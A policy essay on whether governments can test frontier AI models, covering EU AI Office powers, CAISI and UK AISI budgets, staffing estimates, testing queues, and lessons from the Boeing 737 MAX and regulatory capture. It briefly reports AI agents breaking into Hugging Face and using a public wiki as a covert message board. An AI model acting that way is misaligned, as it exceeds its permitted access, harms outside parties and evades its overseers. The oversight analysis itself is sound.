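The EU can compel access, but it still has to notice that something is wrong. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that developers' evaluations of biological risks are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. This makes an unusually weak evaluation harder to spot. The paper also finds that regulators can see little of how developers respond to worrying results.

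Incidents can also alert the regulator, but not always promptly. According to 高, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. It had filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesman would not say when. Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. A regulator that waits for the developer to report an incident may begin its evaluation after most of the damage has occurred.

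One possible answer is to have outside evaluators work inside the company for longer. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could notice weak testing before a model is released. The AI Office is asking who should grade them and when a developer may redact their reports, questions that METR's work at OpenAI had already raised.

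### Could it act at short notice?

A reserve power deters a developer only if the developer expects the regulator to use it in time. Suppose Tern could save €6 million by skimping on its tests and releasing a month early. If the maximum fine is €60 million, skimping pays on average unless Tern thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that the Commission will catch it and impose the full fine. The prospect of losing the European market would deter Tern at lower odds. But the maximum fine hardly matters if Tern is sure that the Commission couldn't organise a competent test.

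How quickly the Commission could evaluate a model is uncertain because Article 92 sets no timetable for consulting the Board or finishing an evaluation. The Commission can set a short deadline for access, but it then needs people ready to start work once it has access. On 23 November, almost four months after the powers took effect, the scientific panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

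Tests and skills also go out of date. Models went from first completing The Last Ones to solving the much harder Zero Energy within about seven months. A regulator that built a cyber test in the spring and put it away until winter might find that every leading model passed it, so the results would be little help in identifying the most dangerous ones. Its staff would also have missed several months of new elicitation methods and practice using them.

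Supporters of the reserve model can reply that the AI Office doesn't need to have the testing skill in-house. METR and SecureBio test models for other clients all year, so they stay in practice whether or not the Commission calls on them. The contracts include on-demand work, which avoids a new tender in an emergency, and the private tests should be ready before anyone needs them. Partner institutes can help as well. Cornelißen reported that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, were testing Chinese open models alongside American and European ones.

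This works well against fading skill, because it keeps someone testing current models, but it does less to ensure that testers are available when needed. SecureBio also builds biological tests for the US testing centre (SecureBio, 2026), so in an emergency both governments could need the same few specialists at once. Some of the European work also depends on donations. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop evaluations for the AI Office's manipulation team, and wrote that the office lacked the capacity to enforce the safety standards. Founders Pledge was appealing for money and had reason to stress the shortage, but a regulator does not fully control its reserve testing capacity if its contractors need donations to finish their tests.

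Contractors also cannot take the final decision. If Tern's engineers call a contractor's test flawed, Commission officials have to decide who is right and defend that decision in court, which takes some testing experience of their own. They can get it by testing open models, which they can download and test without a legal ground or the developer's consent. The Commission could run a rehearsal on such a model with its own staff and a contractor, and publish how many days each step took. Developers would then have some evidence of how quickly it could test their models.

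## Do governments have the capacity to test?

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, ABC News reported on 8 November 2026. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of Congress who want to raise that amount, states that NIST received $1.85 billion for 2026, of which $55 million was for AI, including CAISI's $10 million. The $10 million excludes tests that the NSA and the Energy Department pay for themselves, so it understates federal spending on testing. Even so, CAISI, the civilian centre that most developers deal with, is very small.

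### Money, staff and access

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million for 2026 | About $80 million a year | €9 million for outside contracts, over several years |
| Staff | Part of NIST's AI programme, which has 93 posts in all (2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | 36 in the evaluation unit (July 2026) |
| Technical pay | $143,913 or $169,279 for the new posts it wants | Up to about £145,000 (2025) | EU civil-service scales |
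| Computing | About $1.8 million for equipment in its 2027 request | Priority use of Britain's public AI supercomputers | A contractor provides software and computing support |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power since August 2026 |
| Tests | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by late 2025 | No known Article 92 evaluation by late November 2026 |

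The last row is a poor guide to who tests best. The American figure is the number of evaluations, while the British one is the number of models, and an evaluation can be anything from a few days of automated questions to months of work. For example, CAISI based its cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark, whereas UK AISI built a simulated network for Zero Energy.

CAISI's access to frontier models has grown faster than its budget. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, and they build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through a taskforce called TRAINS. This gives CAISI more expertise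 than $10 million could buy, but these specialists have other jobs and may not be available when a developer is ready to release a model.

Running a finished test is often cheap. UK AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000 in model usage. Most of the effort went into building the range, so a shortage of staff probably limits government testing bodies more than a shortage of computing power. Computing power would matter more for white-box tests in which the evaluators train the model themselves.

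Skilled technical staff are hard to hire on a government salary. The technical posts that CAISI wants to add would pay $143,913 or $169,279, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Stein and colleagues found that average pay for an American deep-learning engineer in 2024 was listed as $150,000 on one salary website and $182,000 on another. NIST can therefore compete for an average engineer, but someone who knows how to draw hidden abilities out of a frontier model can earn far more at a frontier developer.

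CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was still acting director in November. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. Losing them would weaken such a small body, whatever the effect on its independence. Because developers share unreleased models with CAISSI voluntarily, each new director has to earn their trust.

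### How many testers would be enough?

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a market the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of auditors if AI's risks are as serious and uncertain as those of nuclear power or aviation. They expected that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people.

They reached the larger figure by comparing AI with other industries. For each industry, they estimated how many of the regulator's staff worked on checking companies, divided that number by the industry's revenue, and multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, had about 1,822 such staff for an industry with revenue of $63 billion, or 28.9 per billion dollars. Multiplying by 25 gives 723, which they turned into a range of 600 to 900.

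The calculation is linear, so it's easy to repeat for an AI industry four times as large:

| Comparison | Regulator's actual staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | AI at $25 billion | AI at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 400–800 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 28.9 | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | About 40 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |

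Revenue may indicate how much checking an industry could pay for, but it is a bad measure of how much checking there is to do. The aviation comparison implies that a $100 billion AI industry would need between a third more checkers than American aviation has and twice as many, but only the revenue in that calculation has changed. If developers earned four times as much by selling the same dozen models to more customers, testers would have no more models to test. A start-up with almost no revenue could also release a model that needed a month of biology tests.

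The results can be odd. In the nuclear row, about 40 people are scaled up to as many as 2,000 because the market for protecting American nuclear plants from hackers is only about $0.36 billion. The inputs also don't quite match the result. The appendix gives 36 staff for that market, which is 100 per billion dollars rather than 66.7 and would raise the estimate to 2,500.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the figures a first, simplistic estimate, and write that the size of the AI industry does not necessarily match the demand for audits. For their aviation count, they also assume that each FAA office divides its staff evenly among its tasks, because the budget documents don't list staff by task.

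Their other method avoids revenue altogether. They asked 11 specialists from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people each part of an audit would take for one new model. Looking one to three years ahead from 2024, and assuming that the risks proved serious, the specialists gave these ranges:

- Running standard benchmarks would take one to three people for a week.
- Attacks on the model by experts in weapons and other dangerous fields would take 10 to 100 people for a month.
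- Drawing out its abilities with tools and other software would take another 10 to 100 people for a month.
- Judging all the evidence about the model would take 3 to 20 people for a month.

The ranges are very wide and come from only 11 people, but the method does account for the number of models to be tested. Suppose a government wanted 12 testers for each of four threats (cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control), or 48 in total. If they spent a month on each model, they could test 12 a year, or two from each of six developers. To test 24 models a year, the government would need 96 testers or would have to halve the time spent on each model.

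Forty-eight testers is already more than the AI Office has in its evaluation unit. UK AISI could probably provide that number if it were willing to take many of its technical staff off research. CAISI would find it hard to do so, even though by May it had agreements with several of the largest developers.

### Buying the work instead

A government that can't hire enough specialists can pay outsiders to do some of the work. NIST's 2027 request would add $16 million to CAISI's budget, including about $5.1 million for new staff's salaries and benefits and another $5.1 million for research contracts and other outside services.

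Governments can work with companies to build tests, as with the DualChem benchmark, which Scale published in October 2026. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the staff and experience to build a good test. Experts put together 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same process can often make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale kept the data private.

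Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The researchers were most surprised that a model usually answered even when it recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and that it was no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

This is a useful test, and CAISI would have struggled to build it alone. But the first benchmark took 20 months to appear after the partnership began in February 2025. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cared about. Later benchmarks may well be faster once the two sides know how to work together, but Scale has an interest in saying so because it wants to sell more of them.

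Fenkell thinks the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, but an official needs more than the scores to do that. With 600 questions, chance alone could move a score of 67% by about four percentage points either way, so the best models really are better at DualChem than the typical one. But the scores don't show whether those models would bring a novice any closer to a chemical weapon. To find that out, someone has to know which steps in making a weapon are hard, and check that the questions cover them and that the answer key is right.

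The official should also know who owns the supplier and who its other customers are. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem, but a government that relied on Scale for every test would want to be able to check how Meta's models got their scores.

### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX is a more extreme case than DualChem, because the FAA delegated checks to the very company it was overseeing.

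The FAA has to approve the design of every American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. Certification plans set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of a new airliner's design meets the rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020.

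The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. The version Boeing first described to the FAA worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The final version also relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

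A panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had been too little involved to judge for itself whether Boeing's work on MCAS was adequate. In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA had known about problems and not reported them. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

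An FAA team that had followed the software closely would have had a much better chance of noticing that Boeing had changed it. But extra engineers can't stop a company from lying, and they are of little use if their managers ignore them.

Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA now has to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical system, it has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA had already taken back the job of certifying each newly built MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it decided to let Boeing do this again in alternate weeks. The reforms have not removed the conflict of interest. An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against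 the employees who acted for the FAA.

Even the staffing estimates for AI depend on delegation. About 226 of the 1,822 FAA staff counted by Stein and colleagues oversaw manufacturers, individual delegates and delegated organisations. A government that hired 600 to 900 testers based on aviation staffing would be copying an agency that leaves much of the checking to industry.

### What a government has to keep in-house

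CAISI's partnership with Scale doesn't repeat the FAA's mistake, because Scale is not a developer under examination. A regulator that only read a developer's own test results, without testing the model itself, would come much closer to repeating it. As with the MCAS change, a developer could alter its model after reporting the results, and an official who had seen only the original report would not know.

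Governments can safely buy a lot of testing, including the questions, the software and most of the routine runs, but they should keep the work that lets them catch a bad test. Their own staff need to decide which threats matter, since a supplier will naturally propose the tests it knows how to build. They also need to hold some questions that neither the supplier nor the developer has seen. They should rerun a sample of the bought tests, and when a result looks reassuring, they should try to overturn it with their own elicitation. Finally, they need to be told when a model changes and be able to judge which changes call for a new test.

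Judging the evidence and repeating some of the tests takes fewer people than doing everything. Based on estimates from Stein and colleagues' 11 specialists, a government that wanted 12 models tested a year would need 20 to 200 people working full time on expert attacks and elicitation, but only 3 to 20 to judge the evidence. Repeating a tenth of the attacks and elicitation itself would take another 2 to 20 people, for a total of 5 to 40. That is within reach of all three bodies, at least at the lower end.

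The mix of skills matters as much as the number of staff. Of the 34 posts NIST wants to add, 29 are technical, a similar proportion to the FAA's. They include five scientists for AI evaluations, two specialists in offensive hacking and two physical scientists, but no post with biology in its title. CAISI could ask biologists elsewhere in NIST for help, but the same budget request would cut NIST's biotechnology programme by $20.4 million, or 35%, while expanding CAISI's testing for chemical and biological threats. If Congress accepted both proposals, CAISI would probably have to buy most of its biology expertise from outside, and would have fewer colleagues able to judge its quality.

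### Bills and budgets

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would put the American centre into law. At present an administration can rename or reorganise the centre fairly freely, and a law would make it harder to abolish. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill.

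The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient. He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman supported a higher figure but didn't want the question to endanger the bill. Obernolte has also included the centre in a wider draft law with the Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft would override many state AI laws, so the centre's future could depend on a much bigger dispute.

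NIST's own request gives a rough idea of what these sums would buy. It asks for $16 million and 34 posts, or about $472,000 for each post once contracts and equipment are included. At that price:

| Proposal | Yearly budget | Posts it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for 2026 | $10 million | About 21 |
| House bill | $20 million | About 42 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million | About 57 |
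| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | About 210 |

Only the withdrawn amendment would have given CAISSI the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues had in mind. The House bill would authorise less than the administration asked for. Some accounts, including *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), put the request at $28 million, apparently because they also count an adjustment for inflation. Even with the money, hiring takes time, so NIST expects its 34 new posts to provide only 25 full-time workers' worth of labour in the first year.

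With the increase, NIST planned to publish eight reports on tests of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without it. These targets look strange now that the centre has stopped publishing its reports, a change Congress began asking about in August. If the centre keeps its results private, Congress could still ask for a confidential count, but outsiders could not tell whether the extra money had produced more testing.

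By early December Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, although the financial year had begun on 1 October. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). By Gates and Szakal's figures, the bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested and 14% less than in 2026. CAISSI could still get its increase under that total, but other NIST programmes would have to shrink to pay for it.

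The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such funding normally holds agencies near the previous year's level, so CAISSI can't count on the increase when it hires. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which suggests that industry opposition does not fully explain the lack of funding.

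Britain has moved faster. In October 2026 the government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also promised £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the measures as part of a wider package also meant to help AI companies grow. Even spread over four years, UK AISI's extra money would come to about $40 million a year, four times CAISSI's whole budget.

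### Automated tests

Automation could let the same staff test more models. On 27 July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST wants a $16 million increase for CAISI and would spend $11 million of it on "rapid testing" of American and foreign systems. Governments can also share software. UK AISI publishes its evaluation framework, Inspect, so that others can run tests without writing their own from scratch.

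Fast tests would help most with open models, which anyone can test without permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that wants to follow both open and closed models therefore has more models to test and less time before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. It could use cheap automated tests to choose which models to examine more closely.

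However, the quick tests are also the most likely to miss something. People would still have to check the scores for cheating, and METR's experience at OpenAI suggests they can't leave all of the checking to AI.

Automation also saves the least work where governments are most short of staff. Stein and colleagues' specialists thought one to three people could run a set of standard benchmarks in a week, so automating that completely would save at most three person-weeks per model. The expert attacks and elicitation would still take 20 to 200 people for a month, unless AI systems become good enough at attacking other models to take over much of that work.

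## Does required testing create a bottleneck?

A government with too few testers can still test every model if developers are willing or required to wait. How long they wait depends on how fast new models arrive and how much work each test takes.

Testing can delay a release at three points. The model may have to wait for a tester, the test itself takes time, and someone then has to decide what the result means, often after several rounds of questions to the developer.

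Waiting for a reviewer can take longer than the review itself, as an older government scheme shows. NIST runs a programme that checks cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracks one Intel module through the government's part of the process, which took 341 days, from June 2025 to May 2026. The module waited 250 days for a reviewer, nearly three-quarters of the total. The review took 50 days, and the laboratory and the government needed another 41 to settle the reviewers' comments.

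### A simple queue

As a hypothetical example, suppose one team completes an average of 26 evaluations a year, or one every two weeks, and takes models from a single queue in the order they arrive. If the team can complete *C* evaluations a year and *A* models arrive each year, the mean time from a model's arrival to its result is 1/(*C* − *A*) years.

| Models a year | Share of time the team is busy | Mean time to a result | Part of that spent waiting |
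|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 20 | 77% | About 9 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| 24 | 92% | 26 weeks | 24 weeks |

Going from 20 models a year to 24 adds a fifth to the team's work but triples the time from submission to result, even though the test itself still takes two weeks. Delays build up because models arrive in clusters and some tests overrun, and the team can only catch up by using its spare capacity. With 13 models a year, it has room for another 13 and would clear a surprise batch of three in about three months. With 24, it has room for only two more, and the same batch would take a year and a half. If 26 or more models arrived each year, the queue would never stabilize.

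The formula assumes that models arrive randomly at a steady average rate, and that test lengths vary a lot, with many short tests and a few very long ones. It also gives a long-run average, so a new agency that started with an empty queue would take a while to reach delays this long. Real tests probably vary less. If every test took exactly two weeks, the waiting time would halve and the mean in the last row would fall from 26 weeks to 14. If the models also arrived at even intervals, none would wait. Most of the delay therefore comes from irregular timing, which a government can reduce even when it can't hire more staff.

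### How fast models arrive

Twenty-four models a year is a realistic number. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which six models came out, a rate of 24 a year. Google DeepMind alone released four in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. At that rate it would release about 30 a year, more than the team in the example could test. But it may not keep up that pace, and some of those models may have been similar enough to their predecessors to need only a light check.

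Testers have coped so far by working quickly, as UK AISI did in its four working days with GPT-6.2 Astra. A team that took the Code of Practice's 20 business days for each evaluation could complete only about 13 a year, so it could not keep up with even the workload in the first row of the table. A real agency would have several teams that could test a model for different threats at the same time, but the full result would not be ready until the slowest team finished.

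AISI says it saves time by designing and approving its experiments, and drafting the report, before it gets access to the model. This leaves less to do during the testing period and less to argue about afterwards.

### The queue for cryptographic modules

American federal agencies that have to encrypt data may use only validated modules, so a manufacturer without a certificate loses those sales. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and officials from NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, put the testing at two to four months and the queue for review at 13 to 15 months. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people ran the government's side of the programme.

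The queue had been even longer. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* puts the wait for government review under the newest standard at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. Officials responded in 2024 by issuing "interim" certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, staff checked these submissions only for completeness and relied on the laboratory's tests and a signed checklist. In *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), atsec, another testing laboratory, attributed the certificates' lower assurance to "decreased rigor" in the reviews. NIST had accepted less thorough reviews to speed up validation, but Lawlor judged in October 2025 that this had not shortened timelines much.

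NIST then planned shorter reviews for some simpler modules, aiming to clear the queue by mid-2026. It also turned to automation. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delays to incomplete submissions and unclear documents as well as a lack of staff. The software it describes lists the evidence a laboratory needs for its type of module and flags gaps before an official sees the submission. The paper still recommends that a person check that the submission makes sense as a whole, for example that a network switch has not been submitted as software.

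The queue has since shrunk a lot. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded 295 modules in process on 28 June, while NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 183 on 23 November. Of the modules that NIST named in November, only 12 were waiting for a review to begin, eight of them for less than four weeks. All of those under review had been at that stage for less than four months. About 50 were waiting for laboratories to answer reviewers' comments, so much of the remaining delay now comes from settling what the results mean. NIST made several changes at about the same time, and these counts can't show which helped most.

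Private laboratories did all the testing, but a queue still built up at the government office that read their reports. A government that hired private AI evaluators and then insisted on approving every report could end up with the same problem.

### The queue for medical devices

The EU leaves the approval of most medical devices to notified bodies, organisations that national authorities authorise to assess products and issue certificates. When stricter rules took effect in 2021, notified bodies needed fresh authorisation, and few had it. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) counts 18 with the new authorisation in 2020 and 25 in 2021. By late 2022, more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire within about two years. Notified bodies had more than four applications outstanding for every one they had completed, according to BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified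 bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022).

The EU authorised more bodies and gave manufacturers more time. In March 2023 it let many older devices stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if their makers applied for new certificates in time. By February 2026 there were 52 bodies for these devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) found that they had issued 18,010 certificates under the new rules, compared with 1,990 in October 2022.

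A new certificate still took a long time. Of the bodies that had certified a manufacturer's quality system, 62% reported taking 13 to 18 months. When they also had to assess the product, 31% reported taking 19 to 24 months. These times exclude any wait before the body and the manufacturer signed a contract. They may also include older cases, so recent applicants may be waiting less time.

Nobody seems to know exactly how large the backlog is. MedDeviceGuide's *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis* subtracts certificates from applications and arrives at more than 15,000 pending cases. But the Austrian institute's count of applications includes refused and withdrawn ones and thousands of requests to change existing certificates, and a single application can lead to several certificates. A shortage of assessors is also just part of the problem, since only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half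 of the submissions they received were complete.

AI testers will never face thousands of frontier models a year, but governments could easily repeat the EU's mistake of requiring assessments before there are enough assessors. The EU's extension would also be harder to copy, because a new frontier model awaiting assessment has no safety record to rely on, unlike a hospital device that doctors have used for ten years.

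### A deadline or a hold

When testers fall behind, the effect depends on whether the rule sets a hold or a deadline. A hold prevents the developer from releasing the model until testing is finished, so a queue delays the release. If the developer can instead release after a fixed period whether or not testing is finished, a queue leads to shallower tests.

In May 2026, a draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the US government 90 days with a covered frontier model before its release. Most reports described this as "up to" 90 days, which would limit the government's time, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "at least" 90, which would make every participating developer wait three months or more. The final text in the Federal Register allows "up to 30 days". LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, describes this as the one significant change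 from the draft.

President Trump had called off the signing in May because he thought America was ahead of China and did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein develop the competitive argument further. They note that a developer that joins a voluntary scheme releases later than one that doesn't, and that someone could reasonably think the security gained from early access matters less than the harm of slowing the whole industry. They still supported the draft because they expected a government without a settled process to overreact after a serious attack.

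The competitive argument has some force. Recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed ones four to seven months later, so a 90-day wait could use up around half of a closed model's lead, while a 30-day wait would use up a quarter at most. But a developer can keep training its next model during the review, so delaying release doesn't delay research by the same amount. A shorter wait would also give the government and its partners less time before release to find and repair the software flaws that a model would expose.

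The example shows what the shorter period could do to the tests. If the team didn't hurry, the chance that a result was still missing after *t* years would be e^(−(*C* − *A*)*t*), which gives:

| Models a year | No result after 30 days | No result after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 34% | 4% |
| 20 | 61% | 23% |
| 24 | 85% | 61% |

A longer review period doesn't add testers. If 24 models a year each spent the full 90 days under review, a single team would have about six at once. With 30 days, it would have about two. Either way, the team would have about 15 days for each model on average. The longer period lets the team spread out its work when several models arrive together. With only 30 days, three models that arrived on the same day would get ten days each.

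The harm from delaying a release is easy to see, because the developer knows when it wanted to release and can complain. If a deadline makes testers skip their last two weeks of elicitation, nobody outside may notice, and the test results will probably look reassuring. A government that sets a deadline should therefore require its testers to report what they left undone. It would also make sense to allow one short extension when early results are alarming, which would limit the extra delay to the models most likely to need it.

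The American order does not explicitly allow officials to extend the 30-day period. But if the scheme is de facto licensing, as Conner (2026) also argues in *The Many Open Questions*, the limit will in practice work as a hold.

### Ways to shorten the wait

A second team would help the most. If accredited evaluators added a team of the same size and both teams took models from the same queue, then at 24 models a year, each model would take about two and a half weeks instead of 26 weeks. The two teams would have room for 28 extra evaluations a year, compared with two for a single team. They would also be idle more than half the time, and a finance ministry might object to paying for that. The EU's experience suggests that the government would have to accredit the overflow evaluators years before it needed them, and NIST's experience suggests that it would need enough officials to read their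 reports.

Sorting models into risk tiers takes less time than fully evaluating all of them. If a quick automated test sent only 13 of the 24 models on to a full evaluation, those 13 would take about four weeks each, plus the time for the quick test. Because quick tests can miss risks, the team would also have to fully evaluate a few of the models that passed.

Testing a model during training gets some of the work done before the developer is ready to release it. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the final one, though it regards what counts as "similar enough" as an open scientific question. The American order lets developers ask about models still under development. Testers would still need some time with the finished model, because later training can add abilities and the safeguards may not exist at the time of the earlier tests.

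Developers could also book testing dates in advance, so that fewer models arrive for testing at once. This would work better if developers were willing to share their release plans and could stick to them, but competition makes both difficult.

Testers can save time on updates by checking only what changed. NIST acknowledges that a security patch can invalidate a module's certificate under the cryptography programme, so agencies may have to choose between up-to-date software and validated software. The programme accepts narrower submissions for some changes, such as a fix for a known flaw.

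AI models are harder to divide up in this way, because further training can affect many abilities at once. A model can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer, for example when someone else writes better software for running it as an agent. Testers could rerun a fixed set of automated tests after each update or major outside advance, and reopen the full evaluation if the scores jumped. These tests would miss changes in abilities they didn't cover, so testers would need to revise the set regularly.

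### Models that never leave the company

A test tied to release misses any model that a company uses only for its own work. The American order counts its 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, so a company with no such plans has no date to count from. Yet a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A long queue for testing could widen this gap by giving developers a reason to keep their best models in-house for longer.

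California's SB 53 covers part of the gap by requiring large developers to send summaries of their own internal-use risk assessments to the state.

A government could require a test when a model reaches a certain level of capability, or when a company starts to use it widely in-house, rather than at release. AISI has suggested testing a model once it passes the previous state of the art, even during training. This seems a better trigger than release for dangers such as loss of control, but it would put more models in the same queue. If internal models raised the number to be tested in the example from 20 a year to 24, the average time to a result would rise from about 9 weeks to 26. The government would need to find extra testers before it changed the rule.

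## Can a state evaluator be captured?

A government with enough testers and no backlog could still get bad answers, because the testers might serve someone other than the public. Developers might pressure a state evaluator into treating them leniently. Politicians might decide what it finds or publishes. Or the evaluator might depend on developers for information that nobody else has, which can happen without any dishonesty. Any of these could produce the same mild report on a dangerous model, so an outsider can't tell from the report alone which of them happened.

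### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its modern form in 1971. The state can ban, compel, tax and subsidise, so every industry has a reason to try to steer it. Stigler argued that industries usually succeed and regulation mostly works for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but people now identify his article with the idea.

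In the traditional account of capture, established firms use rules to keep rivals out. A large AI developer might likewise welcome a test too expensive for a start-up. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that firms today more often try to weaken regulation, and call this corrosive capture. In a testing body, it would mean shorter tests, milder wording or unpublished reports.

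Capture is much easier to suspect than to prove. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would increasingly side with the railroads as it aged. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

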